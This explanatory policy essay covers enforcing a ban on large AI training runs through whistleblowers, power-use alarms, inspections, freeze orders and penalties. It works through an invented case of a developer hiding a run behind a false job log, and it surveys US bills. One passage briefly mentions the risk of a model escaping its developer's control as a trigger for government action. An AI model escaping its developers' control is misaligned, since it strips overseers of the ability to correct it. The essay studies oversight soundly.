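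The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then built a large secret program behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The program had run for about 15 years when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain during a trip to France in 1989. He described work on plague bacteria that would resist antibiotics. Western governments had suspected a program since a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk, which Soviet officials blamed on bad meat.

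British and American experts visited several of the institutes in January 1991 and saw strong signs of weapons work, but their hosts denied it. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program, and Biopreparat's former deputy head, Ken Alibek, moved to the United States and described it from the inside. Asylum protected Pasechnik well, and he lived and worked in Britain until his death in 2001. However, more than a year passed between his report and the first visit to the institutes.

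**Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz.** In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. Iran had worked on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, since 1985. The group wrongly described Natanz as a plant for making reactor fuel, but analysts used commercial satellite images to identify it as an enrichment plant. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) confirmed this when they visited in February 2003, before the plant had enriched any uranium.

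The group never publicly identified its informants, so outsiders do not know what happened to them. Many analysts suspect that a foreign intelligence agency gave the group the information. The reported location was correct, and inspectors could check it because Iran, unlike Israel, had accepted inspections.

The three programs had each run for roughly 15 to 20 years when these reports appeared, which gave insiders time to change their minds, travel abroad or quarrel with a superior. A secret AI project might need only a few months, so those enforcing a treaty cannot count on insiders having as many chances to report it.

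### Too rare and too easy to plant

Sceptics can point out that few people reported Biopreparat, which employed about 30,000 people at its height. If it averaged half that number over 15 years, Pasechnik's was one report in about 225,000 person-years of work. At that rate, a secret project with 1,000 staff would have about a 0.4% chance of being reported in any year. But most of Biopreparat's staff probably did not know what their work was for. If only one in a hundred did, a project with 1,000 people who understood its purpose would have a 36% chance of being reported in any year. The history is compatible with either figure. Soviet scientists also had fewer chances to travel than most AI researchers have today.

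In a 1958 poll in six democracies, cited by Rotblat, at least half of the respondents in each country said they would report secret attempts to make nuclear weapons. Among scientists and engineers, the figure was 84%. But respondents took no risk by answering, and the poll did not include people living under a dictatorship. Rotblat accepted that most experts expected citizens' reports to be ineffective in dictatorships, but he replied that a treaty could put monitoring offices there and that a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation.

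False reports may be the greater danger. An Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball, who sought asylum in Germany in 1999, told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The United States used the claim to justify its invasion in 2003. Nobody found the laboratories, and he later admitted that he had made the story up. His case shows that asylum meant to protect honest witnesses can also reward liars. Rotblat warned that a state planning a violation might also flood the system with hoaxes to discredit it.

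To deal with false reports, Rotblat proposed ignoring anonymous ones, investigating the person behind each of the others and perhaps punishing deliberate lies. This conflicts with the anonymous channels in Article X, which exist because a named source can be imprisoned, as Vanunu was. The confidential visits can resolve this conflict, because the inspectors know whom they are talking to and can ask follow-up questions, while the state does not know who reported. Baker and colleagues would also pay rewards only for independently confirmed claims. An AI site is easier to check than a laboratory on a truck because a data centre stays in place, although its chips can be moved.

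The main reply to the sceptics is that even rare reports can be useful. A government planning a violation must consider that one of its people might expose it before it gains anything, and Scher and colleagues count this deterrence among the benefits of Article X. History gives this argument only limited support. The Soviet Union ran its program for years despite the risk, and Iran continued to enrich uranium after Natanz was exposed. However, neither government faced a treaty that offered its scientists asylum and regular private meetings with inspectors.

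A government that is not deterred still has to vet its staff and tell each of them as little as possible. These precautions exclude talented researchers and make it harder for the rest to solve problems together. Scher suggests that leaders could add to the pressure by publicly declaring secret AI development a serious offence, even when a superior orders it. In 1973 the director of the CIA, James Schlesinger, ordered all employees to report any activities outside the agency's legal charter. A similar order from a head of government would give an engineer on a secret project something to cite when refusing to take part, and rivals could see whether the leader had issued it.

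## From a warning to an inspection and a penalty

A regulator has to act on a warning before it knows whether the warning is true. Weak evidence can justify a request for records, because the request places little burden on an honest developer. Shutting down the developer's chips is a much greater burden and needs stronger evidence, and sending a manager to prison requires near certainty. The law can raise the standard of evidence at each step, provided the steps follow quickly enough to stop a training run before it ends.

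In this invented case, a national moratorium forbids training runs above 10^25 operations, and a developer has declared a data centre with 10,000 H100s as a site for customer service. On 1 March, the developer secretly starts a run there that would cross the limit on 30 March.

| Date | Step | Who decides | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March | Power alarm | Monitoring staff | Power use outside the site's normal pattern |
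| 10 March | Employee's report | Reporting office | Facts that staff can check |
| 10 March | Demand for records within 24 hours | Head of investigations | Reasonable suspicion, based on specific facts |
| 12 March | Freeze on the chips for up to 45 days | Director of the regulator; a judge reviews the order within three days | Probable cause, meaning a fair probability of a violation |
| 13 March | Inspection | A judge, who issues a warrant | Probable cause |
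| 27 March | Finding | A panel that took no part in the investigation | More likely than not |
| 24 April | Decision on the appeal | A court | More likely than not, with the burden on the regulator |
| May | Penalty | The panel for a fine, a court for loss of the chips, a jury for a conviction | More likely than not; beyond reasonable doubt for prison |

### The alarm, the report and the records

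The site's power use normally falls at night, when fewer customers ask questions. In early March it stays near 12.5 megawatts around the clock. A training run would explain the change, but so would a new customer with a steady workload.

Two days after the alarm, a network technician writes to the reporting office. A manager has told the technician to move all customer traffic to another building and not to discuss it. The technician knows nothing about the alarm.

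The regulator then demands the site's records. It asks about the power use and doesn't mention the whistleblower's report, so the company has no reason to look for a whistleblower. Without the alarm to explain the demand, the company might have guessed that someone had talked. The regulator also asks for every large job since January, because a narrower request could reveal what the regulator already knows.

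The job log arrives the next day. It lists one customer-service job on all 10,000 chips, but the network records show almost no customer traffic.

### Why two sources are better than one

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the country has 10,000 declared sites and 1% of them are breaking the rules. The power alarm flags 80% of violating sites and 5% of compliant ones. Insiders report 20% of violating sites and, through error or malice, 1% of compliant ones, so a violating site is 20 times as likely to be reported as a compliant one.

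| Evidence | Violating sites | Honest sites | Chance that such a site is in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Alarm only counted | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Report only counted | 20 | 99 | 17% |
| Alarm and report | 16 | 5 | 76% |

A regulator that relied on the alarm would be wrong about six times in seven, even though the alarm catches most violations, because honest sites are so much more common. The effect of a second piece of evidence follows from a simple rule:

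new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the evidence is at a violating site

After the alarm, the odds of a violation are 80 to 495, or about 0.16. An independent report multiplies them by 20, to about 3.2, which is a probability of 76%. If the mismatch in the records is also ten times more likely at a violating site than at a compliant one, the probability rises to 97%.

The multiplication works only if the report is independent of the alarm. Suppose the regulator's first questions leaked, and a worried employee then reported that the site was using too much power. Employees at honest sites with an alarm would send such reports almost as often as employees at violating sites, so the probability of a violation would stay near 14%. If the employee also knew a little firsthand, so that the report was twice as likely at a violating site as at an honest one, the probability would rise only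 to 24%.

The reporting office should therefore record when each report arrived and ask how the person learned of the problem. Even when the alarm did not prompt the report, the alarm and a report made in good faith can both be wrong for the same reason. For example, a legitimate upgrade might raise power use and also start rumours among the staff.

Only 16 of the 100 violating sites have both an alarm and a report, so the regulator should act before it has both. Another 64 violating sites have an alarm but no report, as do 490 honest sites. Demanding records takes little enough effort that the regulator can do it for all of these sites, but freezing them all would punish hundreds of honest owners.

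### The freeze, the inspection and the appeal

On 12 March the director orders the developer to stop the job and preserve the evidence. Before anyone cuts the power, engineers save the contents of the chips' memory, which would otherwise be lost, and seal the storage while someone from the regulator watches.

The inspectors arrive the next day. The saved memory holds a model whose weights differ from those in a copy made a few hours earlier, so the chips were training it. The run had reached about 3.8 × 10^24 operations by the time of the freeze, and a settings file shows that the developer planned 1.4 × 10^25.

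The developer has therefore not yet crossed the limit, so the panel can find a violation only if the moratorium also forbids attempts and false records. On appeal, the developer says it would have stopped at 9 × 10^24. The court rejects this because of the settings file and the false log entry, and it rules two days before the freeze expires. A slower court would have had to extend the freeze or return the chips before ruling.

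All of this can be done with existing technology. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates periodic inspections, continuous monitoring of data centres and whistleblower channels as ready to use, with no technical hurdles, but gives a low rating to chips that report their own location. A legislature would still have to create the regulator and the panel and set the deadlines.

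The timetable would be too slow for a larger site. With 100,000 H100s, the developer would cross the limit in about three days, before the alarm on 8 March. The regulator would need a faster alarm or a report made during the preparations. It would also have to freeze the chips before asking for records. A mistaken three-day freeze on 100,000 chips would waste about $14 million of computing at $2 per chip per hour. The law could require the government to compensate the owner, which would also discourage careless freeze orders.

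### Challenge inspections between states

If the site were in another country, no judge could issue a warrant that both governments would accept. A treaty would need to provide for challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of sites suspected of a violation.

The best-known model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Any member can request an inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop an abusive request within 12 hours, but only if three quarters of all its members agree. The accused state receives at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border. It can then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site. They can work there for up to 84 hours, unless both sides agree to an extension.

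No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) from the OPCW, the organisation that carries out the convention. The OPCW had instead run other missions in countries such as Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. No member requested a challenge inspection even after the 2018 attack on the Syrian town of Douma, which killed about 43 people. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, called such a request "uncharted territory".

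Governments probably hesitate to request an inspection because the request is a public accusation. The accuser may have to reveal how it got its information, and it loses credibility if the inspectors find nothing. Many members have also neglected practical preparations. Of 193 members, 51 had not told the OPCW where inspectors could enter the country, and 107 had given no information about radio frequencies inspectors could use.

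The convention's timetable would be too slow for an AI treaty. Twelve hours' notice and a 108-hour wait add up to five days, in which 100,000 H100s could perform about 1.7 × 10^25 operations. An operator can also erase a log in minutes, whereas chemicals often leave traces that are hard to remove. The convention lets the host cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers to protect secrets. An AI treaty would need to make the host preserve its data as soon as it received notice and give inspectors access within hours.

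A moratorium treaty could also let each side carry out a fixed number of inspections a year without giving a reason. New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed up to 18 a year. Under such a quota, an inspection would not imply an accusation, and the inspected government could not tell whether an insider had prompted it.

A recent case in Syria followed information from insiders. In August 2025, weapons experts from the fallen Assad government disclosed an undeclared location, the OPCW (2026) reported. Inspectors postponed their visit because the area was not safe, and asked the Syrian authorities to secure the items. They went only after Syria supplied the necessary safety information in January 2026. In May, another search found dozens of undeclared munitions, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The new government supported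 these searches, but a government hiding a training run would not. Inspectors can also still find old bombs after a delay of several months, but a training run could be over by then.

### Choosing a penalty

A fine deters a developer only if it is large compared with what the developer hopes to gain:

smallest deterrent fine = expected gain ÷ chance of detection and punishment

If a secret run could earn $1 billion and the chance of punishment is 30%, the fine has to exceed $3.3 billion to deter it. A fine of 1% of revenue would be only $50 million for a company with annual revenue of $5 billion, so a moratorium needs other penalties too.

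| Penalty | In the invented case | Who could impose it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | $50 million at 1% of revenue | Regulator or court | May be smaller than the expected gain |
| Loss of chips | Hardware worth about $310 million | Court | The chips may belong to a cloud company that knew nothing |
| Prison | Up to 20 years under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Jury and judge | Slow; the organisers may have hidden who gave the order |
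| Sanctions between states | Trade limits and visa bans | Other governments | Can take years to work and harm the countries that impose them |
| Sabotage or destruction | Loss of the whole site | Another state's armed forces or intelligence agencies | Could start a war |

Al Ramiah and colleagues give seizing illicit chips and fining data centres as examples of enforcement after a violation. Seizure does more than a fine to prevent a second attempt, because the developer has to replace the hardware, which a chip register would make difficult. The court should also order the developer to delete the model. But nobody can prove that no copy remains, which is a strong reason to act before the training run finishes.

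Scher and colleagues propose sanctions, visa bans and similar pressure against a state that breaks the agreement. These could work on a small country that depends on trade with the coalition, but they would work less well against the United States or China, which would lead it. If one of them cheated, the other's most credible response might be to leave the agreement and resume development. Fear of that response might keep both from cheating, but carrying it out would end the moratorium.

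The plan also provides for disrupting the development of superintelligence "if needed", which could mean anything from a cyberattack to an air strike. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in 2023 that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre from the air. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a related proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, relies on deterrence. As Barnett and colleagues describe it, states would threaten to sabotage each other's destabilising AI projects so that none dared to start one.

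A state with nuclear weapons could treat an attack on a data centre as an act of war, or mistake it for the start of a larger attack. The evidence of a violation may also be wrong. If governments bombed every site with a 76% chance of being in violation, about one strike in four would hit a site that had complied. The threat of attack might also lead a government to build its data centres underground or near civilians. Supporters can argue that a credible threat might never have to be carried out, and that a superintelligence would be worse than a damaged building. Even so, an attack can be justified, if at all, only after inspectors have asked for access and other penalties have failed.

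### What the US government can do now

No federal law limits the size of a training run, so the American government would have no violation to punish in the invented case. A June 2026 executive order created reviews of new frontier models, but they are voluntary, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department nevertheless used an older power, export controls, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

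The order shows that the US government can act against a leading developer without a new law. But export controls govern the transfer of technology to foreigners, so they are an indirect way to stop an American company from training a model at home. Withdrawing a finished model also leaves the company free to train the next one.

Three bills would give the Commerce Department clearer powers over frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as they stood in early December. The details of the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders come from a July version, which its sponsor has since revised.

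| Bill | Who checks the models | Control over release | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Emergency orders against development, release or internal use |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval required before release | Power to block dangerous models |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards | Emergency orders, and power to block a release |

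The FRONTIER bill describes its procedure in the most detail. Under the July version, the Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order that expires after 45 days, the period used in the invented case. A final order would require a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" and last 90 days. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) adds that disobeying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day and wilful violations would be crimes.

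These orders would be the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of such a risk. If the revised bill keeps that provision, the government could no longer use export controls for the same purpose. The July version also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the run in the invented case would be too small to qualify.

**MONITOR.** Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require developers to get a licence before releasing a model. This would help a regulator catch a developer that tried to sell a forbidden model, but a developer could still train one and keep it for its own research.

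The SAFE AI bill comes closest to a moratorium. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, limit how fast a developer's models improve or limit "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is such an input, so the office could presumably cap it. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues see as its biggest problem. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would be about eleven times as large by then.

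The emergency powers would be hard to use against someone who had only broken a compute limit. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors want to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Such a danger is hard to show for an unfinished model, so a moratorium law should let the regulator freeze chips on evidence of a forbidden run alone.

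Congress would also have to link these powers to reports from insiders and protect the people who make them. The July version of FRONTIER includes a confidential reporting channel open to the public but no protection for whistleblowers, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Under that version, the technician could have lost their job for using the channel.

### Could the regulator abuse its powers?

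A regulator that can read job logs, obtain power records and question researchers could learn a lot about people who have done nothing wrong. Officials could pass a company's secrets to a favoured rival or to an intelligence agency. They could also use a shutdown order to punish a developer for criticising the government, or because its AI model gave answers they disliked.

The danger would be greater under an international agreement. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but think the present race creates more. Barnett and colleagues call such controls a significant expansion of government authority. They argue that later controls would have to be more invasive, but this will persuade only people who expect dangerous AI to arrive without a moratorium.

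The FRONTIER Act has some of the clearest limits on a shutdown order. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the July version would require each order to include the reasons for it and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to federal court. The Secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding, and would have to send every order to Congress.

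These safeguards make prolonged abuse difficult, but an order could still do harm in a few weeks. A 45-day order against a site with 10,000 H100s would waste about $22 million of computing, and a developer about to raise money could lose far more. Having a judge review the order within three days, as in the invented case, would reduce the damage.

Another safeguard is a narrow definition of when the government may act. Anthropic has proposed one in a draft bill, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale set in California's SB 53 (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage). The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's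 control. This definition would prevent many arbitrary orders, but also keep a regulator from stopping most forbidden training runs. Anthropic would be subject to the law, so it has an interest in a high threshold.

A compute limit can narrow the government's power without making it useless, because it leaves officials less discretion than a test of danger would. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticizes the published summaries of the SAFE AI Act and of similar plans in California for not specifying what evidence would justify a shutdown. A moratorium law could specify that evidence and let the developer's own experts examine the measurements.

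The law could also forbid the regulator to use monitoring data for immigration, tax or political investigations, require staff to delete it after a fixed period, and make misuse a crime. Separate teams could handle the alarms, the reports and the shutdown orders, so that no single official could invent a suspicion and act on it.

The regulator's own employees may be the first to notice abuse. An analyst whose superior orders a false alarm against a company needs the same protection as the technician who reported the secret run, and an office outside the regulator that can receive the report. But this protection and the other legal limits would have little effect in a country without independent courts.
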